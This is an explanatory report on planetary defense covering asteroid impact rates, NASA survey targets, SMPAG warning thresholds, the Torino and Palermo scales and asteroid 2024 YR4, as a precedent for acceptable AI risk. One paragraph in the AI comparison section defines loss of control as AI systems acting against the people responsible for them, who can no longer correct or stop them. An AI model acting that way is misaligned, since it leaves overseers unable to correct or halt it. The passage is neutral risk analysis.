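# What planetary defense implies about acceptable residual risk from AI

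## What is planetary defense, and why is it compared with AI?

Planetary defense is the work of finding asteroids and comets that could hit Earth and preparing to deflect them or protect the people in their way. Astronomers and orbit analysts do most of this work, while space agencies and emergency managers handle the later stages. Although the field is small, governments and scientists have stated what share of the dangerous objects telescopes should find and how probable an impact must be before a warning goes out, and they have estimated the value of reducing the risk further. Most efforts against rare disasters lack figures like these. People who worry about a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence have no comparable numbers, and some of them have looked to planetary defense for a precedent.

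### Near-Earth objects

Asteroids are typically rocky or metallic bodies that orbit the Sun, and comets are typically icy ones. A near-Earth object (NEO) is an asteroid or comet whose orbit brings it close to Earth's. The usual cutoff is an orbit that comes within 1.3 times the Earth–Sun distance of the Sun (Koschny, Fast and Kofler, 2024, *About the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN)*). Nearly all known NEOs are asteroids. Comets that take more than 200 years to circle the Sun also cross Earth's path, but *Defending Planet Earth* (2010), by the National Research Council, a US scientific advisory body, estimates that they account for about 1 percent or less of the total impact threat.

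The damage depends mainly on size, though speed, composition, angle of entry and place of impact also matter. Stony objects a few tens of meters across usually do not reach the ground. Johnson (2025) explains in *Security, Policy and Legal Challenges of Planetary Defense* that air resistance presses harder on the front of the object than on the rear and flattens it, and that the object breaks apart once the pressure exceeds the strength of the material. Its energy of motion then heats a small volume of air, which expands as an explosion. In 2013 an object of about 20 m exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, and the shock wave injured about 1,500 people. In 1908 an object of perhaps 40 m exploded over the Tunguska region of Siberia and flattened more than 2,000 square kilometers of forest. Much larger objects strike the surface and can throw up enough dust and soot to dim the Sun around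 the world.

The table below gives the average time between strikes, anywhere on Earth, by objects of about each size or larger. The intervals for 140 m and 1 km come from *NEOMOD 3* (2024), a statistical model of the NEO population that corrects for the objects telescopes miss. Those for 20 m and 10 km come from *The threat from cosmic flotsam* (Boslough, 2024). For 50 m, the lower figure is Boslough's interval for a Tunguska-sized event, and the upper one comes from an older Scientific American article, *Threatening Asteroids*.

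| Diameter | What it can do | Average interval between strikes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | Explodes in the air; injures people and damages buildings below | about 50 years |
| 50 m | Destroys a city | 500 to 1,000 years |
| 140 m | Devastates a region | 19,000 to 24,000 years |
| 1 km | Disrupts the climate worldwide | 570,000 to 660,000 years |
| 10 km | Causes a mass extinction, as 66 million years ago | about 100 million years |

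These intervals are uncertain. For 10 m objects, *NEOMOD 3* gives an average of about 40 years between impacts, while counts of fireballs in the atmosphere suggest about 10. Estimates also differ at 140 m. In *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025) simulated the paths of five million imaginary NEOs over 150 years, and three hit Earth, or about 4 chances in a billion per object per year. Multiplying that by an estimated 22,800 real objects over 140 m gives a yearly probability of about 9 in 100,000, or one impact every 11,000 years. This is roughly twice the rate in *NEOMOD 3*. The paper acknowledges that three hits are too few to give a reliable rate. One hit fewer would have given 6 in 100,000, and one more would have given 12 in 100,000.

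A factor of two is still modest for an event that nobody has observed. Nugent and colleagues also list earlier estimates. One from 1958, 4.6 in 100,000 a year, is close to the 4 in 100,000 estimated by two studies published in 2021 and 2024. Others are further off, by up to a factor of about ten. But the broad agreement, over decades in which astronomers discovered thousands of new objects, suggests that the undiscovered NEOs move on much the same kinds of orbits as the discovered ones.

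The chance of an impact in any given year is the same whether the last one was ten years ago or 20,000. At the rate of Nugent and colleagues, someone who lives 71 years, the global average, has about a 0.6 percent chance of being alive when an object over 140 m hits somewhere on Earth, or about 0.3 percent at the *NEOMOD 3* rate. The chance of dying in the impact is far smaller, since many such objects would fall in the sea or on thinly populated land.

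### Who does the work

NASA set up its Planetary Defense Coordination Office in 2016 to run the US effort. The office funds telescope surveys and research on deflection, and warns the rest of the US government about possible impacts. The survey telescopes send their measurements to the Minor Planet Center at the Smithsonian Astrophysical Observatory, which collects observations of small bodies from observers worldwide and gives new objects their designations. The Center for Near-Earth Object Studies (CNEOS) at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California then uses those measurements to compute precise orbits and the chance that any of the objects will hit Earth.

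The European Space Agency (ESA) makes the same kind of calculation at its NEO Coordination Centre. The first few observations of an asteroid never fix its path exactly. In *The weird, high-stakes plan to save Earth from a world-ending asteroid* (Torbet, 2026), the ESA mathematician Marco Fenucci describes "a cloud of possible orbits" that all fit the measurements. Analysts project these orbits forward and check which ones hit Earth. The impact probability is roughly the share of the orbits that hit, so it reflects astronomers' uncertainty about one asteroid's path.

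ESA's *Newsletter December 2026* (2026) counts 43,227 known near-Earth asteroids and 125 known comets. Of these, 2,221 are on ESA's risk list, which includes every known object with an impact probability above zero, however small. The list's length is therefore a poor guide to the danger. According to NASA, no known asteroid larger than 140 m has a significant chance of hitting Earth in the next 100 years.

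Two international groups, which the United Nations endorsed in 2013, connect the national programs. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) brings together the people who search for NEOs, compute their orbits and model the effects of an impact, and it issues a warning if a threat appears. IAWN's *Membership* listed 88 signatories in December 2025, from national space agencies to amateur astronomers with their own observatories. IAWN's *Summary* (2026) of its February meeting names the four centers the network relies on for official orbit analysis: CNEOS, ESA's centre, the Minor Planet Center and an Italian service called NEODyS. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) consists mostly of space agencies and had 20 members after its October 2025 meeting, according to its *Summary of the 25th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025). If IAWN reports a large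 enough object, SMPAG works out which space missions could inspect or deflect it. NASA's DART spacecraft showed that deflection is possible in 2022, when it shifted the orbit of a small asteroid.

Neither group can order anyone to act. Johnson points out that IAWN receives no money from the United Nations and that SMPAG's recommendations do not bind its members. No world authority has weighed the danger from asteroids on behalf of everyone they threaten and decided how much risk to accept. The best-known targets come from the US Congress, which told NASA to find 90 percent of the objects above certain sizes.

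### Measuring the risk that is left

Residual risk is the risk that remains after protective measures. For asteroids, it comes mostly from undiscovered objects, and partly from the possibility that a known one turns out to be too large or too close to deflect. Boslough compares a survey to looking both ways before crossing the street. Looking gives the pedestrian a chance to act and usually shows that the road is clear, though it does not change whether a car is coming.

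Completeness is the share of all objects above a given size that a survey has found. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Preparedness Strategy for Near-Earth Object Hazards and Planetary Defense* (2023), the US government's plan, put it at about 95 percent for objects over 1 km, about 42 percent for those over 140 m, and below 8 percent for those over 50 m. There are up to 1,000 objects in the first group, as many as 25,000 in the second, and probably more than 230,000 in the third.

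Astronomers know how many objects they have found but have to estimate the total, so the share they have found is also an estimate. For objects over 140 m, Grav (2023), in *The NEO Surveyor Near Earth Asteroid Known Object Model*, estimated 38 percent, while two other studies that Nugent and colleagues cite estimated about 47 and 55 percent. Size is also uncertain because telescopes measure brightness, and a small pale asteroid can look the same as a large dark one. Torbet quotes an ESA astronomer who says that 99 percent of the really dangerous objects, which the article takes to be those over 100 m, have already been found. That contradicts the survey studies, and a figure so high is plausible only for objects of about a kilometer or more.

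An event's expected deaths are its probability, usually per year, multiplied by the number of people it would kill. An event with a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing all 8 billion people alive has expected deaths of 8,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000, or 8,000 a year, although almost every year would have no deaths from it and a year in which it happened would have 8 billion. An event with a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of killing 8 million people also comes to 8,000 a year, but many people would not regard the two as equally bad. Nugent and colleagues make a related complaint that averaging in asteroid statistics can hide the rare impacts with global effects behind the far more numerous ones that do local damage.

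The same arithmetic explains a surprising result in the first quantitative assessment of the asteroid risk, which the planetary scientists Clark Chapman and David Morrison published in 1994. They assumed that any impact by an asteroid above a certain size, somewhere between 0.5 and 3 km, would kill a quarter of humanity, and they calculated a few thousand expected deaths a year. With today's numbers, a quarter of humanity is 2 billion people, and one such impact every 600,000 years or so gives about 3,300 deaths a year. Yet Boslough notes that there is no direct evidence that an asteroid has ever killed anyone. Almost all the expected deaths come from a kind of impact that has not happened in recorded history.

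Surveys have since lowered the estimate. If astronomers have found 95 percent of the kilometer-sized objects and none of those is on course to hit Earth, only the undiscovered 5 percent contribute to the risk, and the estimate falls from 3,300 to about 170. Boslough estimates the remaining risk at about 100 a year. He adds that newer airburst simulations suggest that smaller objects than scientists had thought might cause a global catastrophe, which would offset part of the reduction. New research can therefore raise an estimate of residual risk even when the objects themselves have not changed.

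Acceptable risk is a level of risk that a decision-maker or a society is prepared to leave in place. Unlike the other three terms, it cannot be worked out from observations. Estimating that asteroids cause 100 expected deaths a year does not tell us whether that is acceptable, because the answer depends on what a further reduction would cost, who would pay and what else the money could do. A risk can also persist without anyone having accepted it. More than nine in ten of the objects that could destroy a city are still undiscovered, mainly because small, faint objects are hard to see.

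### The comparison with AI

Catastrophic risk from AI usually means loss of control or large-scale misuse. In loss of control, AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them, who can no longer correct or stop them. In large-scale misuse, people use AI to do harm they otherwise couldn't, such as engineering a disease or disabling a country's power supply. No one has a catalog of such events from which to calculate a rate, and experts' probability estimates are personal judgments that differ enormously. No government or international body is known to have set an agreed acceptable level for this risk, whether as a yearly probability or as a number of expected deaths.

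Asteroids seem a useful comparison for AI because in both cases the worst outcome could kill a large part of humanity, there is no experience of it to learn from, and the people exposed have mostly had no say. Governments settled on numbers for asteroid risk despite these difficulties. But asteroids are a natural hazard, and the rate at which they strike hardly changes from century to century. People are building AI systems deliberately, for the benefits they expect, and the danger may grow or shrink with each new system and with the precautions its developers take. A number that suits asteroid risk may therefore mean little for AI.

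The numbers used in planetary defense may not all reflect judgments about acceptable risk. A goal of finding 90 percent of the objects above some size could mean that Congress was willing to live with the remaining 10 percent, but it could equally reflect what telescopes were able to do by a certain date at a tolerable price. Similarly, a 1 percent chance of impact sets off an international warning, but that does not mean anyone considers a 0.9 percent chance acceptable. A comparison with AI therefore has to establish whether each part of planetary defense reflects a judgment about how much risk is acceptable and, if it does, whether the reasons for that judgment hold for a danger that people create themselves.

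## Why do asteroid surveys aim to find 90 percent?

US asteroid surveys have worked toward two goals. In 1998, NASA promised to find 90 percent of near-Earth objects larger than 1 km within ten years. Astronomers call this the Spaceguard goal, after a survey that a NASA workshop proposed in 1992. In 2005, Congress told NASA to find 90 percent of those larger than 140 m by the end of 2020. Scientists wrote a good deal about why they chose those two sizes, but much less about why they chose 90 percent rather than 80 or 99.

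### The Spaceguard goal

Asteroids roughly 1 km wide are where impacts begin to cause global rather than regional disasters. According to NASA's *Study to Determine the Feasibility of Extending the Search for Near-Earth Objects* (2003), scientists in 1992 thought that an object had to be at least 1.5 to 2 km wide to damage the environment worldwide. Such impacts happen about once in a million years and could kill a billion people or more, or about a thousand expected deaths a year. The planners chose a lower threshold of 1 km and hoped to establish with certainty whether such an impact was coming in the next century, though a catalog missing 10 percent of the objects cannot quite provide that certainty.

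The deadline changed more than the percentage did. The 1992 workshop expected to reach 90 percent in 25 years. In 1995 a working group under the geologist Eugene Shoemaker proposed 60 to 70 percent in ten years and 90 percent in fifteen. By 1998 NASA was promising 90 percent in ten. Carl Pilcher, then the agency's science director for solar system exploration, told a House subcommittee that astronomers could count the NEOs "in a reasonable time, about a decade, with an achievable increase in funding". In 1997 the surveys were finding objects at barely a tenth of the necessary rate. Pilcher based his case on what better cameras and more telescope time would make possible, and he did not discuss how much risk the undiscovered 10 percent would leave.

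### How NASA's 2003 team arrived at 140 meters

By 2003 astronomers had found more than half of the kilometer-sized objects, and NASA asked a team led by Grant Stokes of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory whether to look for smaller ones. The team of twelve astronomers, engineers and military space specialists estimated how many objects there were and how much harm they would do, simulated the telescopes that might find them, and compared the cost of each telescope with the value of its discoveries.

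The team fitted one curve to the available counts of near-Earth asteroids. It puts the number wider than D kilometers at 942 ÷ D^2.354, so halving the diameter multiplies the number by about five. Only about a fifth of these asteroids, called potentially hazardous objects, have orbits that pass within 7.5 million km of Earth's. The team counted only these because many of the others would need thousands of years to drift into Earth's neighborhood. That left about 20,000 objects over 140 m. At the team's rate of 8.4 hits per billion years for each object, one of them would strike about every 6,000 years. That is three or four times as often as *NEOMOD 3* estimates, which suggests that the 2003 team overestimated the frequency of these impacts.

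The team then worked out the harm separately for land, sea and the global climate. On land, it multiplied the area that a blast would flatten by the average density of people on Earth. An object 157 m wide would destroy everything within about 40 km. That circle covers 9.7 millionths of the Earth's surface, so on average it would contain 58,000 of the 6 billion people then alive. Objects of about that size strike once in 14,000 years, so they add about 4 expected deaths a year. The total for all sizes was about 60 a year, half of it from objects under 140 m. This calculation treats people as spread evenly over the Earth. When the team instead laid its blast circles over a population map, about three-quarters of the impacts killed nobody, and an impact that killed anyone came once in 1,500 years.

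For impacts at sea, the team used a model by Chesley and Ward, who counted the people living close enough to the shore, and low enough, for the waves to reach them. The result was 182 people a year, with the largest share from objects about 250 m wide. Most of the waves would be only a few meters high and run a kilometer or less inland. The team expected most people to escape and perhaps 10 percent to die. It treated the 182 as a stand-in for property damage but still added it to the deaths from the other two categories, so the study's headline "casualties" include many people who would lose a house but survive.

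For global effects, the team extrapolated from an earlier review of how large impacts affect the climate. The team assumed that objects under about 1.4 km would cause no worldwide deaths, that those of about 1.6 km would kill 10 percent of humanity, and that the share would rise in steps to 90 percent at 10 km. These assumptions gave an estimate of about 1,000 deaths a year before any searching. Raising the impact energy needed for each level of deaths by a factor of four reduced the estimate to about 320, while lowering it by the same factor increased the estimate to about 3,100.

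Surveys were already shrinking these totals, so the team estimated what would remain at the end of 2008. It simulated five more years of work by LINEAR, the Lincoln Laboratory telescope that had found more than half of the known hazardous objects, and counted only the harm from objects still undiscovered. The team estimated the residual risk at 293 casualties a year, rounded to 300, with a plausible range of 81 to 1,105. Land impacts accounted for 17 percent of it, tsunamis 53 percent and global effects 30 percent. The team warned that its figure for large objects might be two or three times too high, because the simulation included only LINEAR.

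The team next compared 28 telescope options, with mirrors from 1 to 8 m wide on the ground and from 0.5 to 2 m in space. A program simulated the orbits of an artificial population of asteroids over years and worked out which ones each telescope would detect, allowing for weather, moonlight and other things that interfere with real observations. Location could matter more than size, since a 1 m telescope on Mauna Kea in Hawaii did better than 2 m and 4 m telescopes in the American Southwest. Only a 1 m or 2 m telescope in a Venus-like orbit could finish the job in ten years, while three 4 m telescopes on the ground would need about fifteen.

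The cost of each option was the price of building it and running it for ten years, with a reserve of 25 percent. The benefit came from two sources, cataloging and warning. If C is completeness, the yearly benefit of cataloging is

C × (harm to people + harm to property).

If W is the chance that a telescope notices an uncataloged object in the days or months before it hits, the yearly benefit of warning is

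W × (1 − C) × harm to people.

The second formula excludes property because a short warning lets people leave but does not save their buildings. The team put a dollar value on each death averted and found that the benefits exceeded the costs in the first year of operation in nearly every case it examined.

The team then had to recommend a target. It wanted to remove 90 percent of the risk from objects smaller than 1 km, which would require a catalog 90 percent complete down to 140 m. Such a search would take 7 to 20 years, cost between $236 million and $397 million, and cut residual risk from about 300 casualties a year to under 30. It would also find nearly all the remaining large objects and about half of the objects 50 m wide.

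### Why the goal leaves out most comets

NASA's team left long-period comets, those with orbits of more than 200 years, out of the goal partly because they add little risk. Between 1900 and 2002, 155 near-Earth asteroids came within 15 million km of Earth, compared with two long-period comets, both in 1983, a ratio of about 1 percent. An earlier estimate had put the comet threat at 11 percent of the asteroid threat, but that would require about 415 sizable comets to cross Earth's orbit every year, and observers were seeing fewer than four. The team also reasoned that a catalog does not help much against objects that astronomers first see a few months before they could arrive. It concluded that the money would do more good spent on finding asteroids.

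Comets account for about one percent of the original risk but a much larger share of the risk that remains after a good survey. The team estimated about 10 expected deaths a year from comets, compared with roughly 1,250 casualties from asteroids before any searching. Once a survey had cut the asteroid figure to under 30, comets would add at least another third. Comets matter even more for the largest impacts, since the team thought that comets wider than 5 km might strike nearly as often as asteroids of that size. Leaving comets out makes sense for someone trying to remove as much risk as possible with a limited budget, but someone trying to bring the total below a fixed level would have had to count them.

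### The 2005 mandate and the 2017 update

Congress put the team's two numbers into law in the NASA Authorization Act of 2005. According to the National Research Council, the act required NASA to detect, track, catalog and characterize at least 90 percent of potentially hazardous objects larger than 140 m by the end of 2020. In 2016 NASA asked another team, again led by Stokes, to revisit the same questions with better data. *Update to Determine the Feasibility of Enhancing the Search and Characterization* (Stokes, Barbee and colleagues, 2017) recommended the same goal, although the risk that motivated it had changed a great deal. The yearly figures in brackets are each total multiplied by its shares.

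| | 2003 study | 2017 update |
|---|---|---|
| Residual risk before the new search | about 300 casualties a year | about 180 |
| Share from land impacts | 17 percent (about 50) | 5 percent (about 9) |
| Share from tsunamis | 53 percent (about 155) | about 1 percent (about 2) |
| Share from global effects | 30 percent (about 90) | 95 percent (about 170) |
| Residual risk after the new search | under 30 | under 80 |
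| Length of search | 7 to 20 years | 9 to 25 years |
| Cost, in dollars of the year | $236–397 million | $750 million–2 billion |

Tsunamis went from the largest part of the estimated risk to almost nothing. The 2003 figure of 155 people a year was already open to three objections. It counted everyone in the flooded area, and if only a tenth of them died, the figure falls to about 16 deaths a year. It also assumed too many mid-sized objects, which caused most of the tsunami damage. If the real number is up to four times smaller, 16 becomes between 4 and 16. Finally, the planetary scientist Jay Melosh argued in 2003 that small impacts make short waves, which break as they cross the continental shelf and lose much of their force before they reach the coast. Chesley and Ward had treated this as one uncertainty among several. This arithmetic is only a rough check, because the 2017 team revised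 its damage estimates for every kind of impact, but it shows that the figure could fall to about 2 a year without any dramatic discovery.

Removing the tsunamis would by itself have raised the global share. But expected deaths from global effects also roughly doubled, from about 90 a year to 170, even though astronomers had found more of the large objects in the meantime. Stokes and colleagues must therefore have judged large impacts to be considerably deadlier than the 2003 team had, or thought that smaller objects could have global effects.

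In the 2003 figures, objects larger than 140 m accounted for more than nine-tenths of the remaining tsunami risk but only about two-fifths of the remaining risk on land. Much of the danger on land came from objects of 50 to 140 m, so without the tsunami risk, the 2003 method would have pointed to a smaller size. The 2017 study arrived at 140 m again after the tsunami estimate collapsed, but it also used a different population estimate and a different model of damage on land. These changes may have offset one another, so the agreement between the two studies doesn't show that 140 m is a natural boundary.

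The size of the benefit is also puzzling. Stokes and colleagues expected the search to cut residual risk from 180 casualties a year to fewer than 80, a fall of a little over half. They also wrote that the search would capture 99 percent of the risk to people from an impact without warning, and NASA's *New Report Assesses Status of Detecting Near-Earth Asteroids* repeated that figure to the public. If the 99 percent applied to those 180 casualties, fewer than 2 a year would remain.

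The two figures most likely use different baselines. The 180 is what would remain in 2023 after existing surveys had found most of the large objects. The 99 percent seems to cover the whole catalog, including everything astronomers had found since the 1990s, and so to be measured from the risk before anyone searched. If that risk was about 3,300 expected deaths a year, as Chapman and Morrison's method gives with today's numbers, then 1 percent of it is 33. This matches "fewer than 80" only loosely, so the 80 is best read as a ceiling. The team also wrote that the search would eliminate essentially all the remaining global risk, which would leave much less than 80.

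### What a 90 percent catalog leaves

If objects over 140 m hit Earth once every 20,000 years on average, and astronomers have cataloged 90 percent of them, an uncataloged one hits about once every 200,000 years. With 42 percent cataloged, as the US government estimated in 2023, the interval is about 34,000 years. If there are 25,000 such objects, a 90 percent catalog would still miss 2,500.

The calculation assumes that the missing objects are as likely to hit as the others, which may be too optimistic. NASA considers objects on nearly circular, Earth-like orbits the most likely to hit, according to sorae's *小惑星を探す望遠鏡の巨大な日よけ NASA宇宙望遠鏡「NEOサーベイヤー」の組み立て進む* (2026), an article on a Japanese space-news site. Such objects are easiest to find in the direction of the Sun, where telescopes on the ground see poorly. However, surveys find large objects more easily, so the missing ones tend to be near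 the bottom of the size range and would do less damage.

A survey changes what people know and what they can do about an impact, but not whether an asteroid will hit. At the same rate of one impact in 20,000 years, the chance of an impact in the next century is 0.5 percent, or 1 in 200. Suppose astronomers find every object over 140 m and compute its orbit exactly. In 199 cases out of 200, they will learn that no object that size will hit in that century, and the estimated risk will fall to zero. In the remaining case, they will learn that a particular object will hit, and the estimated risk will rise to 100 percent. The average over all 200 cases is still 0.5 percent, and the survey saves lives only if people act on what it finds.

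A survey saves lives if it finds an object on course to hit Earth early enough for people to deflect it or leave the area. NASA's 2003 team treated every cataloged object as harmless in its benefit formula, reasoning that astronomers would find a dangerous one decades ahead and that someone would then deflect it. That may be optimistic. If deflection worked four times out of five, a 90 percent catalog would leave 10 percent of the original risk from uncataloged objects and another 18 percent (a fifth of 90) from cataloged objects that people failed to deflect. Impacts would then come about every 71,000 years, instead of every 200,000 if deflection always worked. DART is some evidence that deflection can work, but it tested only one asteroid, which was not heading for Earth.

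This is why the wording changed between the two studies. The 2003 team wrote mostly of risk "eliminated", although it conceded that a catalog "does not actually eliminate the hazard of impact". Stokes and colleagues preferred the term "characterized", and called the remaining risk "uncharacterized". The newer terms are clumsier but more accurate. Characterized risk is risk that astronomers have assigned to particular objects, nearly all of which turn out to be harmless.

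### The missed deadline and NEO Surveyor

NASA knew well before 2020 that it would not meet the deadline. In 2017, it reported that astronomers had found just under 8,000 of the estimated 25,000 objects over 140 m and were adding about 500 a year. At that pace they would reach 90 percent, or 22,500 objects, in about 2046. Three years after the deadline, more than half had still not been found, and even the highest estimate of the share found is well below 90 percent.

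Ground-based telescopes were never likely to finish the work quickly. NASA explains that some of the objects are as dark as charcoal, some are very small, and many stay in the glare of the Sun. Stokes and colleagues concluded that the 140 m goal would require a telescope in space. Infrared telescopes suit the task because they detect the heat asteroids give off, and sunlight warms even dark asteroids that are hard to see. The 2003 team had considered infrared but set it aside because detectors with enough pixels did not exist and the cooling equipment would have been heavy and used a lot of power.

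NASA is now building such a telescope, NEO Surveyor, which has a 50 cm mirror and will watch the sky at two infrared wavelengths. NASA plans to launch it no earlier than September 2027, and The Planetary Society's *NEO Surveyor, protecting Earth from dangerous asteroids* gives June 2028 as the latest date. It will operate between Earth and the Sun, 1.5 million km from Earth, at a point where it needs little fuel to hold its position. A sunshade about 6 m long will let it look as close as 45 degrees to the Sun and help keep the instrument cold without coolant or a refrigerator. According to sorae, NASA announced in October 2026 that engineers had finished fitting and testing the solar cells on the shade.

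The mission's first survey will last five years. NASA's stated target is to find at least two-thirds of the unknown objects over 140 m, while The Planetary Society describes the target as two-thirds of all potentially hazardous asteroids of that size. By NASA's definition, the survey would raise completeness from 42 percent to about 81 percent, not counting what ground telescopes find in the meantime. GB News' *Nasa shows off asteroid-hunting spacecraft set to help defend Earth* reports an aim of 90 percent within ten years of launch, which would be 2037 at the earliest, seventeen years after the deadline in the law.

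### Is 90 percent a judgment about tolerable risk?

There is some case for reading the 90 percent target as a judgment about acceptable risk. Congress set the percentage by law and could have set a higher one. The Spaceguard goal also reflects a judgment about which harms matter most, since it put global catastrophe ahead of much more frequent regional disasters.

But the documents mostly suggest that 90 percent was a practical target, not a judgment about acceptable risk. NASA's 2003 team introduced its target under the heading of establishing "a realistic goal". It held 90 percent fixed, as the 1992 and 1995 reports had done, and calculated the corresponding asteroid size. It did not compare 90 percent with 80 or 95, and it never argued that 30 casualties a year was acceptable. It recommended that a search remove as much risk as possible per dollar. The law also calls for "at least" 90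 percent, which makes the number a minimum amount of work.

The history of the two goals suggests that the first was a work target rather than a tolerable level of risk. Five years before the Spaceguard deadline, NASA was already asking how much smaller the asteroids in the next search should be, and its advisers judged the remaining risk of 300 casualties a year well worth reducing. When the National Research Council began its own review a few years later, congressional staff asked the committee to consider whether the discovery goals should change. The surveys simply carried on when the second goal's 2020 deadline passed with fewer than half the objects found, whereas an engineer who finds that a dam exceeds its permitted risk has to repair it or lower the water.

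Searching for asteroids brings diminishing returns, though whether 90 percent is the point where it stops being worth the money is a separate question. A telescope finds objects fastest in its first year and more slowly every year after that, because it finds the easiest ones first. In the 2003 figures, a single 1 m telescope on Mauna Kea costs $32 million and returns about $4.1 billion in benefits over ten years. Three 4 m telescopes cost $234 million, about seven times as much, and return about $4.5 billion, about a tenth more.

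Even so, the extra $202 million buys nearly $400 million of benefit in ten years, and far more over a century. Extra spending also pays for itself beyond the 90 percent goal. Both the 1 m and the 2 m telescope on a Venus-like orbit would reach 90 percent within ten years. The 2 m telescope costs $46 million more, and the team estimates that it adds about $840 million in benefits over a hundred years. The true added benefit is probably smaller, because those estimates rest partly on the tsunami figures that the 2017 team abandoned and count benefits late in the century almost as heavily as early ones. But it would have to be about eighteen times smaller before it no longer covered the extra cost.

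On these numbers, a cost-benefit test would have supported searching past 90 percent. The goal was set there because it was a familiar target that telescopes could reach in a couple of decades, at a price NASA thought it could ask for. For its smallest objects, the team wrote that a search with enough time and money could catalog almost everything down to 50 m.

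## When does a possible impact trigger action?

SMPAG, the group of space agencies that plans deflection missions, accepted three thresholds for how probable an impact must be before someone warns governments or starts designing a spacecraft. It did so at a meeting in Vienna on 1 February 2017. SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* gives a reason for each threshold.

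### The three thresholds

| Action | Probability of impact | Time until impact | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAWN issues a warning | over 1 percent | any | over 10 m |
| Emergency planning begins on the ground | over 10 percent | within 20 years | over 20 m |
| SMPAG begins planning space missions | over 1 percent | within 50 years | over 50 m |

IAWN's warnings start at 10 m because most objects above that size could have some effect at ground level. SMPAG described the 1 percent threshold as a compromise between being "overly alarmist" and warning too late for anyone to act. Its other reasons included that people and governments can grasp a figure like 1 percent, and that an occasional alert shows that IAWN is working.

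Emergency planning depends on knowing where the object might fall. The possible impact points form a strip across the Earth's surface called the risk corridor. SMPAG reasoned that once the chance of impact reached 10 percent, the corridor would be clear enough for the places along it to begin emergency plans. It set the minimum size as low as 20 m because the damage at Chelyabinsk, from an object of about 18 m, had been unexpected.

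Planning for space missions starts at the lower probability because missions take far longer to prepare. With several decades of warning, a first spacecraft could inspect the asteroid and leave a radio transponder with it, so that analysts could track it more precisely before anyone tried to move it. Telescopes measure brightness, so SMPAG also stated each size limit as an absolute magnitude, which is an object's brightness at a standard distance. Higher magnitudes mean fainter objects. SMPAG was deliberately cautious in using magnitude 26 for 50 m, which assumes a very dark asteroid that reflects only 3 percent of sunlight. An asteroid of the same brightness that reflected 14 percent would be only about 22 m wide, so some objects that trigger mission planning would turn out to be much smaller than 50 m.

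### The Torino and Palermo scales

Astronomers describe impact threats to the public on the Torino scale, which grades them from 0 to 10 by the probability of impact and the object's estimated size. The Planetary Society's *Should you be worried about Asteroid 2024 YR4?* describes 0 as no chance of impact and 10 as a certain impact likely to cause planetwide devastation, though in practice level 0 also includes chances too small to deserve attention. An asteroid reaches level 3 if it has at least a 1 percent chance of hitting and could cause localized destruction, and level 4 if the destruction would be regional. Apophis, which is about 335 m wide, reached level 4 in 2004 with a 2.7 percent chance of impact. The much smaller 2024 YR4 stayed at level 3 in 2025 with a 3.1 percent chance. The boundaries between levels are partly a matter of convention, and *2024 YR4* (2026), a study that searched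 old telescope images for the asteroid, calls the scale "semi-arbitrary".

Specialists also use the Palermo scale, which compares the threat from one object with the background risk, the average risk from all objects of that size or larger. The formula is

Palermo value = log₁₀ [ P ÷ (f × T) ]

where P is the probability of impact, T is the number of years until the possible impact, and f is the number of impacts per year with at least the same energy. The scale's designers set f at 0.03 × E^(−0.8), with E the energy in megatons of TNT. A value of 0 means that this one object is as likely to hit as all other objects of its size or larger put together over the same period. A value of 1 means it is ten times as likely, and −2 means a hundredth as likely. Analysts generally treat values below −2 as unimportant, values between −2 and 0 as worth monitoring, and positive values as a reason for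 some concern.

For 2024 YR4, NASA's size estimate in January 2025 was about 56 m. At an impact speed of 17 km per second and the density of ordinary rock, that gives about 8 megatons. The background rate f is 0.03 × 8^(−0.8), or 0.0057 a year, about one impact every 176 years. When the probability peaked at 3.1 percent on 18 February 2025, the possible impact was 7.8 years away, and the background risk over those years was 4.4 percent. The Palermo value was therefore log₁₀ (3.1 ÷ 4.4), or about −0.16. The published peak was −0.18, and a slightly smaller estimate of the asteroid's mass would account for the difference. The same calculation gives −1.96 for the first estimated probability, 0.05 percent, which agrees with NASA's record that the Palermo value started just above −2.

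The negative Palermo value at the peak, which suggests that 2024 YR4 was less threatening than the background, depends on an old estimate of how often such objects strike. *Potential impactor 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia 2025), a briefing by the CNEOS analyst who followed the asteroid most closely, puts the average interval between impacts of this size at about 5,000 years. At that rate, the background risk over 7.8 years falls to 0.16 percent and the Palermo value rises to about +1.3. Even an interval of 1,000 years would give +0.6. On current estimates, 2024 YR4 was for a few days several times more likely to hit Earth by the end of 2032 than all other objects of its size combined, and possibly twenty times more likely.

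### Asteroid 2024 YR4

The thresholds had their first real use in January 2025. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025) reconstructs what happened from interviews with 36 specialists and about 900 emails. ATLAS, a NASA-funded survey run by the University of Hawaii, discovered the asteroid on 27 December 2024 with a half-meter telescope in Chile. It had passed Earth two days earlier at 2.2 times the distance of the Moon. Its orbit takes almost exactly four years, which brings it back near Earth in 2028 and 2032. Soon after the discovery, the software at CNEOS, ESA's centre and NEODyS each calculated a roughly 0.05 percent chance that it would hit Earth on 22 December 2032.

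Astronomers nearly had the means to settle the matter within a week. Radar measures an asteroid's distance far more precisely than an ordinary telescope, but only while the asteroid is close. The Goldstone radar in California could have reached 2024 YR4 until about 29 December, but the asteroid was out of range by the time CNEOS had confirmed its level 1 rating on the Torino scale. The larger Arecibo radar in Puerto Rico could have observed it for a few days longer, but Arecibo collapsed in 2020. According to Borzych, Farnocchia estimates that Arecibo alone could have determined the orbit by 2 January as well as all the optical observations did by June.

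The impact probability kept rising through January. Around 21 January, CNEOS put it at 0.5 percent, NEODyS at 0.89 and ESA's center at 0.99, just short of the 1 percent threshold. The three centers kept their separate methods but compared which observations each one trusted. According to Farnocchia of CNEOS, they agreed that small differences did not matter but that their estimates should all cross 1 percent at the same time, which they did on 27 January. This made the warning clearer, but it also shows how a sharp threshold makes people care about a few hundredths of a percent.

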